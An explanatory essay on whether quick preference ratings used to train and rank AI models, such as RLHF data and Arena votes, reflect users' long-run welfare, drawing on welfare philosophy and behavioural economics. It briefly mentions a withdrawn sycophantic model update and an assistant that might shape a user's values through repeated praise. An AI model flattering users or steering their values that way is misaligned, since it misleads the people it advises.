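# Do quick preference ratings track people's long-run welfare, and how could that be checked?

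## What does a side-by-side rating record, and how is it used?

A preference rating is a quick judgement of an AI system's answer. It can be a choice between two answers, a score, or a thumbs up or down. The rater may be a paid annotator or the user who asked the question. The companies behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude collect a great many of these ratings, which they use to train models to write answers that people will like and to decide which of two models is better. The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

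Suppose someone with a steady job asks an assistant whether to leave it and open a café. One reply only encourages them, praising the idea and their courage and suggesting names for the café. The other mostly asks about savings and rent. A rater reads both and picks one. If the café opens, it will take a year or two to succeed or fail, and the rating will be in a dataset long before then. It also isn't obvious which reply is better, because someone with plenty of money who has hesitated for ten years may need the encouragement.

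Long-run welfare means how well a person's life goes over weeks, months or years, by a standard that somebody has to state. Do preference ratings agree with it, and how would anyone know, when people give ratings within minutes but their long-run welfare can take years to observe?

### Collecting a comparison

In a side-by-side rating, someone supplies a prompt, one or two models write answers, and a rater compares the answers and chooses one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did this in its early work. Crowdworkers opened a chat and wrote whatever they wanted help with. At each turn they saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued from there. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. The chat couldn't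 continue until the worker chose a reply, so the choice had to be made on the spot, and nothing that happened after the chat could influence it.

OpenAI used a faster variant for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had each rater rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons, all from one person's impression of one prompt.

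### What the rater knows

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors often had to guess what someone else wanted, and they could not see how the answer would be used. At one stage they were also asked to mark answers as "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this label because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answers, and relied instead on narrower ones, such as whether an answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant. This is direct evidence that paid raters struggle to judge an answer's later effects from the prompt and answer alone.

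A contractor who reads the café question does not know how much the asker has saved, will never find out how things went, and bears none of the consequences.

Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own prompts, so they knew what they meant. But they were paid to chat about any topic that interested them, so they probably had no real decision, such as whether to sign a lease, that depended on the reply. Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant and did not expect much fact-checking. They report that workers often preferred replies with broken web links. Workers and Anthropic's own researchers agreed on the better reply about 63% of the time, and OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

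Ordinary users are better placed to judge. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, shows a case where ChatGPT gave him two replies and asked him to pick one. The replies were nearly identical in content, which gives some idea of how noisy this kind of data can be. A user who asks about the café knows the savings, the rent and the spouse's opinion, and will live with the result, but has to choose a reply before seeing that result.

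A thumbs up or down comes from the same people but records less, because there is no second answer to compare with. It also comes only from those who bother to click. A user could go back to an old conversation after the café fails and press thumbs down, but probably few do.

Side-by-side votes are also used to build public leaderboards. The most prominent is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type a prompt and compare answers from two anonymous models. Visitors see the models' names only after they vote. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain that they chose pairs over scores because it is difficult to get a large crowd of strangers to apply the same scoring standard. Visitors who can't choose may press "tie" or "both are bad". By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports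 a later total of over 3 million. Conversations in the 2024 data averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes followed a single question and answer. Some visitors surely bring real problems and will act on what they read, while others are there to see which model is cleverer. The data do not separate the two groups.

These votes have commercial value. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert reports that Arena reached annualised revenue of roughly $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to companies.

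### From votes to a score

A pile of votes is not yet a ranking. The usual way to turn one into the other is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer (or every AI model, if the aim is a leaderboard) has a hidden score r, and that the scores determine how often raters will choose A over B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling* that adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score of 3 has meaning only relative to another score.

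If raters choose the encouraging café reply 70% of the time, the left-hand side is 0.7. Rearranging gives exp(rA - rB) = 0.7/0.3, so the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Such gaps can also be expressed in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings. Bai and colleagues give a conversion of about 174 Elo points per unit, so this gap is about 147 points.

The gaps also add up. If a third reply, a flat "don't do it", loses to the savings-and-rent reply 70% of the time, then encouragement leads the flat refusal by 1.69. The model predicts that encouragement would win about 84% of the time, even if no rater ever saw those two together. This lets a leaderboard rank dozens of models even when raters have rarely compared many of the pairs directly.

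So what does 0.85 leave out?

The gap doesn't measure how much the difference between the answers matters. If 70% of raters had preferred one answer to a question about which font to use on a menu, the gap would still be 0.85. Some developers also ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer. Bai and colleagues collected this information, discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences, and counted the rest equally. Weighting comparisons by strength of preference still wouldn't measure the stakes, because people can feel strongly about minor choices such as fonts.

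It also leaves out who prefers which answer. A 70% win rate could mean that every rater wavers, or that seven out of ten are certain of one answer and three are certain of the other. As an invented example, suppose ten people ask about cafés and all get the encouraging reply. Seven vote for it and are each one unit of welfare better off. The other three have no savings, would have voted for the questions, and lose ten units each. The encouraging reply wins 70% of the vote but leaves the group 23 units worse off. The formula allows this outcome, and we couldn't detect it from the votes.

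The equation also has no term for when a vote was cast. A vote cast two years later, by someone who had seen the café's accounts, would enter it in the same way, but developers don't have votes like that.

Finally, a comparison does not record whether either answer was good. As Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, the chosen answer is often merely better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1.26 million blind Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, keeping only pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. In fourteen pairs that met often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend,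 so a record of winners alone would have missed the change. They interpret the change as a rise in people's standards.

That result partly supports the use of side-by-side ratings, because a measure that stays stable as people's expectations change is useful for ranking models. It is less useful for judging whether the better of two café replies was good enough to act on.

The score predicts crowdworkers' choices well, which is what it was built to do. Bai and colleagues compared the gaps between their fitted scores with the choices crowdworkers made, and the match was very close for models trained on helpfulness data alone. When two responses' scores differed by 0.85, crowdworkers chose the higher-scoring one about 70% of the time. This kind of calibration cannot show whether those choices predict anything else.

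### Reward models and RLHF

Training requires far more judgements than people can supply, so developers fit a reward model, which predicts how highly raters would score a new answer. The reward model is a language model altered to output a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, adjusting it until the chosen answers tend to score higher. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the rater's choice. A score gap of 0.85 in the right direction gives a penalty of 0.36, and the same gap in the wrong direction gives 1.20. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the assistant answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm shifts the assistant towards answers that score higher, with a further penalty for straying too far from where it started. In InstructGPT, each round ended after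 one prompt, one answer and one score, so training did not include what happened when someone acted on the answer.

The method worked very well when judged, again, by raters' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of GPT-3 without this training, which had 175 billion. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists the assumptions that RLHF inherits from older fields, including that a higher reward score corresponds to better behaviour. This is close to true by definition for a machine that has to use as little energy as possible, but somebody would have to check whether it holds for advice about leaving a job.

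### What laboratories combine with human ratings

Developers also use signals other than human ratings. For mathematics and programming, they can use verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that developers use preferences when there is no right answer. Even then, an AI grader, which is a language model, can compare the answers instead of a person. This is much cheaper, and Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that many teams new to RLHF skip human data altogether. He says it is not known how the leading laboratories divide the work between people and AI graders.

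OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest statement from a laboratory, though it is a little old by now. It describes reward signals that cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Before a release, OpenAI also tested the new model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. OpenAI did not give weights for any of these measures. It published the post after releasing an update that had added thumbs data as an extra reward, then withdrawing it within days. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum.

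The newer signals help little with the café question. No program can check whether somebody should open a café. An AI grader could apply a written standard, such as that a reply should ask about savings before encouraging anyone, and might do so more reliably than a tired annotator. But it would be grading the same text at the same moment, and would have no more information than the annotator about what happened next. For personal advice, the training signal is probably still a person's or an AI's immediate impression of the answer, plus whatever rules the company has written down.

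The production schedule makes it hard for ratings to take long-run outcomes into account. The typical data contract that Lambert describes in *Preference Data* runs for about six weeks, with a new batch of ratings every week, and the team hopes to see its model improving by the fourth or fifth week. Six weeks is too short to learn, for example, whether a new café will be profitable.

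## What counts as serving a person over time?

Even if a developer waited two years and then found out what had happened to everyone who asked about opening a café, it would need a way to tell whose life had gone better. Profit alone isn't enough, because some owners of profitable cafés are miserable and some people look back fondly on a café that failed.

Take one asker and imagine both histories. After the encouraging reply she opens the café. Two years later she works seventy hours a week, feels tired and worried most days, earns less than she used to, and has high blood pressure. She has also learned to run a business, made friends all along the street, and says she is satisfied with her life. After the reply about savings and rent she keeps her job. Her days are more pleasant and her health is better, but she is less satisfied with her life and still thinks about the café. (One person's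 history couldn't settle which reply is better advice, since good advice sometimes ends badly. But we would have to score her history before we could average it with anyone else's.)

### Four standards for a later outcome

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of what makes a life good for the person living it into three families: hedonism, desire theories and objective lists. Psychologists who study happiness often use a fourth standard, life satisfaction, a person's own judgment of their life.

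For a hedonist, a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known hedonist, measured each feeling by its intensity and duration. Two years of tired, worried days add up to a lot of pain by that measure, so the savings-and-rent reply served her better. Robert Nozick objected by imagining a machine that would give someone whatever experiences they most wanted for the rest of their life, such as running a café they love, without their knowing that none of it was real. If only experience matters, she should plug in. Nozick thought this would be a big mistake, because people want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. Hedonists can answer that people get more pleasure when they care about real activities for their own sake, so we would expect people to reject the machine even if only pleasure mattered.

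On a desire theory, a person does well when they get what they want. She wanted a café, so the encouraging reply wins. But which of her desires should count? The encyclopedia tests several versions against awkward cases:

- If only present desires count, then a furious teenager who holds a gun to his head to punish his mother would be better off pulling the trigger.
- If we add up satisfied desires over a whole life, we run into a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A drug gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which a free supply then satisfies. Taking it up would add thousands of satisfied desires and seems to make nobody's life better.
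- If desires about one's life as a whole take priority, an orphan raised in a monastery does best by staying there, even though he has no idea what the alternatives are like.

These cases are a reason for the theory to count informed desires, meaning what a person would want if they knew all the relevant facts. A considered preference is similar, but it is what a person would choose with relevant information and time to reflect. By this standard, the café question depends on whether she would still have wanted the café had she known about the seventy-hour weeks, which nobody recorded. The savings-and-rent reply has an advantage here because it would have helped her find out. But on the encyclopedia's account, the person must actually have the desire. If she would have preferred her job when fully informed but never came to want it, keeping the job satisfies no desire.

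Even informed desires can seem a poor guide to what is good for a person. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this is the best life for her. Others conclude that certain things, perhaps including knowledge, friendship and health, are good for people whether or not they want them.

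Judged by a list of goods, the café is better for her in some ways and worse in others. The job is better for her health, but the café brings her new skills and friends, and the list provides no way to weigh these goods against each other. Critics also call such lists élitist, because whoever writes one seems to be telling other people what is good for them. A hybrid theory answers this objection by counting the listed goods only when the person enjoys or wants them. Another option is to put autonomy on the list. A reply that helps her make an informed decision then does her some good, whatever she decides.

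Life satisfaction favours the encouraging reply, because she says she is satisfied with her life as a café owner. Actual desire also favours that reply, while felt experience favours the other. Informed desire depends on a fact nobody knows, and the items on the list are split between the two replies. I made up the histories to produce this result, but they aren't unusual. A study that reports only that one reply was "better in the long run" would leave out which account of welfare it used, and the
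 result depends on that choice.

### What can a choice reveal?

Economists avoided much of this argument by inferring welfare from choices, because pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people. If someone picks x when y is also available, economists say x is "revealed preferred" to y and treat it as better for that person. Preference ratings fit easily into this tradition, because leaderboards and reward models also start from what people pick.

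A rater, though, is choosing between two texts. Even if every choice reveals what is best for the chooser, a rater who picks the encouraging reply reveals only that she would rather receive that reply. Her rating doesn't show whether she would rather have the café than the job.

There is also a more general problem with inferring welfare from choices. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) separates two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels. In the paper's hypothetical example, a patient with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he has no preference between the toasters. They have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

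People with ordinary memories make related mistakes. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began the same way, then continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the long one, although it involved more pain in total.

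Their explanation is that people remember an episode by roughly averaging its worst moment and its end. The 21 participants who felt the pain ease as the water warmed rated it, on average, 8.5 out of 14 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If 8.5 was also the worst moment, the remembered pain would be about 8.5 for the short trial and (8.5 + 4.4)/2, or about 6.5, for the long one. Of these 21 people, 17 chose the long trial, compared with only 5 of the 11 who felt no clear easing.

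The cold-water experiment matters for any plan to replace quick ratings with hindsight ratings, which people give after seeing what followed from an answer, or a simulation of it. The participants had lived through both options and still picked the one with more pain. The episodes were short and the participants passive, so the result may not carry over to two years of running a café, but it does show that people can misjudge an outcome even after experiencing it.

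Kahneman and colleagues propose a standard that bypasses memory. Record how the person feels at each moment, convert the readings to a suitable scale, and add them up:

total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is the feeling at time t and v is the conversion. An hour of a given feeling counts the same whenever it occurs. The standard therefore does not favour a plan that brings a month of excitement and then years of debt, though someone choosing in the first month might.

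It also means that order doesn't matter. Two bad years followed by eight good ones count the same as eight good years followed by two bad ones, whereas some philosophers think a life that improves is better than one that declines, even with the same total. *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (Mitrouchev, 2023) raises philosophical problems with this time neutrality and with the related assumption that improving one stretch of time always improves the whole. Kahneman and colleagues themselves limit their method to cases where a separate value judgement has already made experience the relevant standard, so we cannot use it to decide whether to judge the café by her feelings.

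### When choices conflict

Other economists were reluctant to stop using choices as evidence of welfare. Bernheim argues that attempts to measure well-being directly run into serious conceptual difficulties. He and Antonio Rangel worked out how much can be learned about welfare from choices alone, even when people choose inconsistently. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008), a working paper later published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2009, starts by describing each choice situation as a pair (X, d).

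X is the set of options, given the information available to the person. The ancillary condition, d, covers features of the situation that may affect the choice but that an outside evaluator treats as irrelevant to how good the options are, such as the time of the choice, the wording, and which option is the default. One suggested test for telling them apart is to imagine somebody else deciding on the person's behalf. A red car is red whoever picks it, so colour belongs to the option. "Chosen by her at midnight" is no longer true if somebody else chooses, so it belongs to d.

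Next, the analyst decides which choice situations to take guidance from. Call this collection G. The rule is then:

x is better than y if, in every situation in G where both are available, she never chooses y.

Bernheim and Rangel write this as xP\*y. They prove that the relation has no cycles, so if x is better than y and y is better than z, z cannot be better than x. Also, if she picked an option in any situation in G, no other option available there can count as better for her. Of all the rules with that second property, theirs ranks the most pairs.

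Now let x be opening the café and y keeping the job. Just after the assistant's encouraging reply, she chooses x and sends in her resignation. A month later, before it takes effect, she chooses y and withdraws it, though nothing about the café or the job has changed. The rule doesn't rank either option above the other, because she has chosen each when the other was available.

More choices wouldn't help. If she chose the café on nine evenings out of ten, the Bradley-Terry formula would put it ahead by ln(9), or about 2.2, while Bernheim and Rangel's rule would still give no ranking. They consider following the more common choice, but object that there is no natural way to count situations and that the person may think most clearly in the rare situation.

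To get a ranking, the analyst has to remove one of the choices from G and give a reason. The reason Bernheim and Rangel favour is that the person misunderstood what was on offer. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, when the traffic comes from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that these visitors wanted to be hit by a car. Similarly, if she had misread the café's monthly rent as a quarterly one, the first choice would be suspect. Removing it leaves only the choice of the job, so the job ranks higher. If instead she withdrew her resignation because she misread a bank statement, the second choice should be removed, and the café ranks higher. A simple test of what she knew at the time might be enough to show whether she made either mistake. But if the landlord raised the rent during the month, the options themselves changed,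 so the two choices don't conflict.

Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking her which of the two choices should count would not settle the question, because her answer is one more choice, made at a particular time and in a particular mood. If asked a month later, she may well side with whatever she prefers then. Giving her answer priority would need its own justification, and asking her to choose how to choose would lead to a regress.

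Their method makes it hard to use ratings as a guide to welfare. It can handle contradictory choices, but it needs a record of what the rater understood, which a thumbs up doesn't include.

### Is there a true preference underneath?

When a person's choices depend on some irrelevant detail, many behavioural economists treat the inconsistency as a mistake and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This is usually called preference purification. Applied to AI, it would mean correcting the ratings for haste and ignorance to find out what the user really wanted.

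Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that people always have true preferences for purification to uncover. They argue that purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that economists have assumed this inner agent without explaining how it reasons. In an experiment they use as an example, the median value of a coffee mug was $3.12 for students choosing between a mug and money, and $7.12 for students who already had the mug and could sell it. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it which price is the mistake.

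They develop the point with an invented character called SuperReasoner, who has the feelings of an ordinary man called Joe, together with perfect memory, intelligence and self-control. In a cafeteria, Joe takes whichever of cake or fruit is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner might do the same. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but that doesn't tell him how to weigh health against enjoyment, and there may be no correct formula. If his reasoning leaves the matter open, he breaks no rule of logic by following his inclination, which, like Joe's, follows the display. Removing every error from Joe's thinking would then leave his choice as dependent on the display as before.

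The café example has the same structure. The encouraging reply draws her attention to independence, while the other draws it to security. Even if she understood the figures perfectly, she could lean one way after the first reply and the other way after the second.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as when households pay more for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. So their objection allows for correcting a rating when the rater misread the rent, but not for assuming that a unique answer will remain after all such corrections. They regard Bernheim and Rangel's approach as similar to purification, but the objection seems to apply less strongly to it, because Bernheim and Rangel allow some pairs of options to stay unranked.

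The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defence of purification they criticised, holds that a preference is a judgement about what is better, all things considered. In his view, satisfying a preference does not itself make someone better off, but the preference is useful evidence of welfare when it is self-interested, well informed and undistorted. A preference rating might therefore be good evidence about menu fonts and poor evidence about careers, and one could try to find out which kinds of choices it is good evidence for.

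Hausman also replied to the case of Joe. If Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can say that he prefers fruit. This requires only facts about Joe, and we don't have to assume a perfect reasoner inside him. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that Joe may also value small pleasures and spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had reached the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. We can treat his regret at the mirror as his real view only if we have already decided that he weighs things correctly there and wrongly in the cafeteria.

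In a later reply, *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) distinguishes procedural rationality, which is roughly how well a person reasons, from structural rationality, which is roughly whether their attitudes fit together. Beck argues that structural rationality can make sense of purification without an inner agent. This is a promising answer to the charge of bad psychology, since we can notice that someone's attitudes clash without supposing there is a flawless reasoner inside them. It is harder to see how we could decide which attitude to change on the basis of consistency alone. A person who says that health matters most to her and also wants a job with seventy-hour weeks could become consistent by giving up either attitude.

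### Does the later self have the final say?

Joe at the mirror raises a question that any study of later outcomes must face. If a person liked a reply at the time but regrets it two years later, why should the regret count for more?

One reason to trust the later verdict is that the person knows more by then. She has seen the accounts and found out what a seventy-hour week feels like. People are also poor at predicting such things. Kahneman and colleagues cite evidence that they underestimate how much they will get used to new circumstances, good or bad. When the later verdict rests on facts like these, the earlier self would probably have deferred to it, since she too wanted a café she could bear to run.

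But two years can also change what a person cares about. Perhaps running a café has taught her to prize independence, whereas two more years in the office would have taught her to prize quiet evenings. She might then approve of whichever path she took, and a survey would find satisfied people after both replies, from which we could conclude little. When she asked the question, she had neither set of values, and learning more about cafés wouldn't necessarily have given her either. Worse, the assistant itself might have changed her values by praising the café for months until she wanted nothing else. If later approval were the only test, this would count as a success.

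Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who chooses one thing in advance and another when the moment comes. Economists disagree about which choice is the better guide to what serves that person, and choices alone can't settle the question. Some favor the advance choice because temptation isn't yet at work. Others say that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them.

One of their formal results even favours the earliest self. In a standard model of an impatient consumer who spreads spending over many periods, they count only decisions that fix the whole plan at once. A plan is then optimal exactly when it is best from the point of view of the first period. This is because in later periods the consumer can no longer choose what happened earlier, so we never observe how her later selves would trade the past against the future. The same applies to hindsight about the café.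 If she says two years later, "I wish I had kept my job", she gives nothing up by saying so, because she can no longer choose to keep it.

Regret can still be evidence, and a hedonist or a believer in objective lists wouldn't need to give either self the final say. On their view, each self's judgement is evidence of how her life went, and either can be wrong. For those who do want to rely on her own judgement, the safest cases are those in which both selves agree. Bernheim and Rangel show that, under certain conditions, their rule is equivalent to treating each ancillary condition as a separate self with its own consistent ranking, and counting one option as better than another only if every self ranks it higher. If she wanted frank questions about money when she asked, and is still glad of them two years later, we hardly need a theory of personal identity to say that the reply served her.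 When the two selves disagree, a researcher can look for a mistaken belief behind one of the verdicts. Sometimes there won't be one, and the researcher can then report the disagreement as the result.

All of these approaches still give preferences a central place, whether informed, corrected or unanimous. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects preference as the basic target for AI systems. If that view is right, a better estimate of what the café asker wants, now or in two years, would still be an estimate of the wrong thing. We could instead judge the reply by the standard we expect of a competent adviser, who would mention the rent even to a client who hoped not to hear about it. That standard doesn't depend on whether we consult her present or later self. Somebody would have to write it, though, and her preferences would still be useful evidence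 about whether it was written well.

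## Why might a quick judgement differ from a later one?

The café asker could give the encouraging reply a thumbs up today and wish two years later that she had never read it. Some of that change might come from things she couldn't have known, such as the landlord doubling the rent, and no way of collecting ratings would have helped with those. But psychologists and economists have also found reasons why a quick rating can be wrong even when the rater has all the facts. They have found a few reasons why later ratings can be wrong too, so when the two disagree, we can't assume the later one is right.

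### Opinions made on the spot

Someone who prefers tea to coffee can remember that preference when asked. But a person asked which of two replies about leaving a job is more helpful may not already have an opinion, and has to form one from whatever comes to mind. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. It can depend on details that shouldn't matter. For example, people choose differently when they hear that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when they hear that it has a 10% mortality rate.

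Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, looked for signs of this in existing ratings. One of their sources was PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries scored AI answers from 1 to 100. Some people had scored the same answer more than once. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same stock reply to "Hello". Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same non-committal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

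The researchers examined 44 such cases, with gaps of 15 to 90 points. They judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real opinion and gave a number because the task required one. They attributed another 14 to constructed preferences. The Kanye answer, for example, could seem balanced or evasive, depending on which thought came first. These 44 cases can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers picked them for their large gaps. Among all the identical or nearly identical pairs they found in PRISM, about one in five differed by 15 points or more.

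Ghafouri and colleagues also tested the effect of wording. They used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, and found three pairs of prompts that, in their view, asked for the same thing in different words. A person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

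Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether this inconsistency could change a majority verdict. They measured how much each person's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, compared with random sets of that person's scores. They then repeatedly drew panels of five people and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. They report that removing the more inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts, but in their appendix they count 17 flipped prompts out of 150, or 11.3%. Another 11 flipped when they kept only the inconsistent annotators. Together the two counts make 18.7%, so the larger figure may combine two tests, and about 11% seems safer.

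Even 11% is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater's scores ought to vary within a theme. The annotators who counted as consistent also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others made the panels stricter as well as more consistent. The annotators were also rating requests rather than answers. The repeated ratings in PRISM are more direct evidence that the same person can judge the same answer differently.

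If the person asking about the café has no settled view on how blunt an adviser should be, she might prefer encouragement on Monday and questions about her savings on Tuesday. With enough raters, this random variation would average out. But if most people notice the same thing first, such as a warm opening sentence, collecting more ratings would only make developers more confident in the wrong answer.

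### Seeing two replies at once

People usually compare options when they choose, but then live with only one. Someone looking at two houses sees at once that one is a third larger. After a year, the owner rarely thinks about the house she didn't buy. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argue that comparing options makes people overestimate how much some differences will matter to them.

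In one experiment, they asked students to imagine selling a book of their own poems. One group saw four sales figures together and predicted, on a nine-point scale, how happy each would make them. Other groups saw only one figure each. The average answers were:

| Copies sold | Students who saw all four figures | Students who saw only this figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
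| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who could compare the sales figures rated selling 240 copies 5.2 points higher than selling 80. When separate groups each saw only one figure, the difference was only 0.7 points. Selling 80 copies instead of none made a large difference in both conditions. Hsee and Zhang's explanation is that a person who sees a single value can usually tell whether it is good or bad, but not how good or bad. Comparison therefore exaggerates differences of degree, while the difference between good and bad still matters when people see only one option.

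Another of their experiments used real experiences. Some students in China chose between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one, and 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. Other students got one option without knowing about the other. They rated their experience on a scale from -4 to 4, and the average was 2.41 for those who wrote about a success and -0.71 for those who wrote about a failure. The size of the chocolate made no detectable difference to how much these students enjoyed it.

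Hsee and Zhang also asked some students to choose for other people and pick whatever would make them happiest. Again, 65% picked recalling a failure and eating the larger chocolate. A paid annotator is in much the same position, comparing two replies on behalf of a user who will normally see only one.

The evidence for this bias is mixed. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the experiments, but not the chocolate one, with 824 people recruited online. They found the effect again in the poem-book experiment, but not consistently in the other, in which people dealt with lists of pleasant or unpleasant words.

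If the theory is right, a side-by-side rating could give too much weight to the difference between a reply that suggests twelve names for the café and one that suggests eight. Someone who received only the shorter list would hardly miss the other four. But whether a reply mentions money at all is more like the difference between selling no books and selling eighty, and here comparison may even help. A reader who sees only the encouraging reply might never notice that it leaves out the rent, whereas seeing the other reply would remind her. Rating a single reply with a thumbs up or down avoids the exaggeration, but the user also loses the reminder.

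### Longer answers

Length is one of the easiest differences to see when two replies are side by side. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses PRISM to examine which features of an answer go with high scores. It analyses 29,347 answers from 21 models, comparing only answers that one person received to the same prompt, and adjusts for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher on the 100-point scale. Lists and headings added 1.93 points per standard deviation, and refusals or disclaimers took off 2.14.

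Words of caution made almost no difference, at 0.05 points. Yet in a survey beforehand, the same people rated the importance of safe answers at 80.5 out of 100 on average. Counting cautious phrases is a crude way to measure safety, so this doesn't prove that people ignored it. But it gives some reason to think that the reply about savings and rent, which is mostly caution, would gain little from that caution.

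Raters who scored longer answers higher weren't necessarily fooled by length. The median answer was only 57 words long, and some were probably too short to be much use. In their written comments, at least 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers at some point, and at least 7% asked for shorter ones. Length wasn't randomly assigned, so longer answers may have scored well because they contained more information. When Chen and colleagues compared pairs of answers written by the same model later in a conversation, the advantage shrank from 5.56 to 1.84 points per standard deviation of length. A developer therefore couldn't correct for padding by applying the 5.56 figure to every rating. The models date from late 2023, and people may feel differently about the length of newer models' answers.

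In the same data, people tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative, although the link was weak. The density of names and numbers in an answer, which might seem a better clue, was almost unrelated to how factual people thought it was. If raters treat length as a sign of thoroughness, they may rate a long reply that gets the café owner's business rates wrong above a short one that gets them right, and the owner won't discover the mistake until the bill arrives.

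### Predicting how it will feel

A rater who takes the café question seriously has to imagine what each decision would be like. Psychologists call this affective forecasting. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2003) divides such a prediction into four parts: whether the feeling will be pleasant, which emotions it will involve, how strong they will be, and how long they will last. People are rarely wrong about whether something will be pleasant, but they have more trouble predicting the strength and duration of their emotions.

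In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors how happy they would be after being given or refused tenure (a permanent post). The professors expected a refusal to make them much less happy for several years. But academics who had been refused tenure within the previous five years reported being about as happy as those who had received it. The predictions and the reports came from different people, so this isn't a perfect test, but the gap between expectation and report is hard to dismiss.

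Quick judgements can differ from later ones partly because people underestimate how much they will adapt, and partly because they imagine the wrong moment. *Affective forecasting* (2025), a review by the Happier Lives Institute, a wellbeing research organisation, explains that people who try to judge how happy a blind person is tend to imagine becoming blind, when they should imagine being blind. The café asker may similarly imagine handing in her notice and opening the doors on the first morning. She is less likely to imagine a wet Tuesday in her second February, and the encouraging reply, with its list of names, doesn't help her do so.

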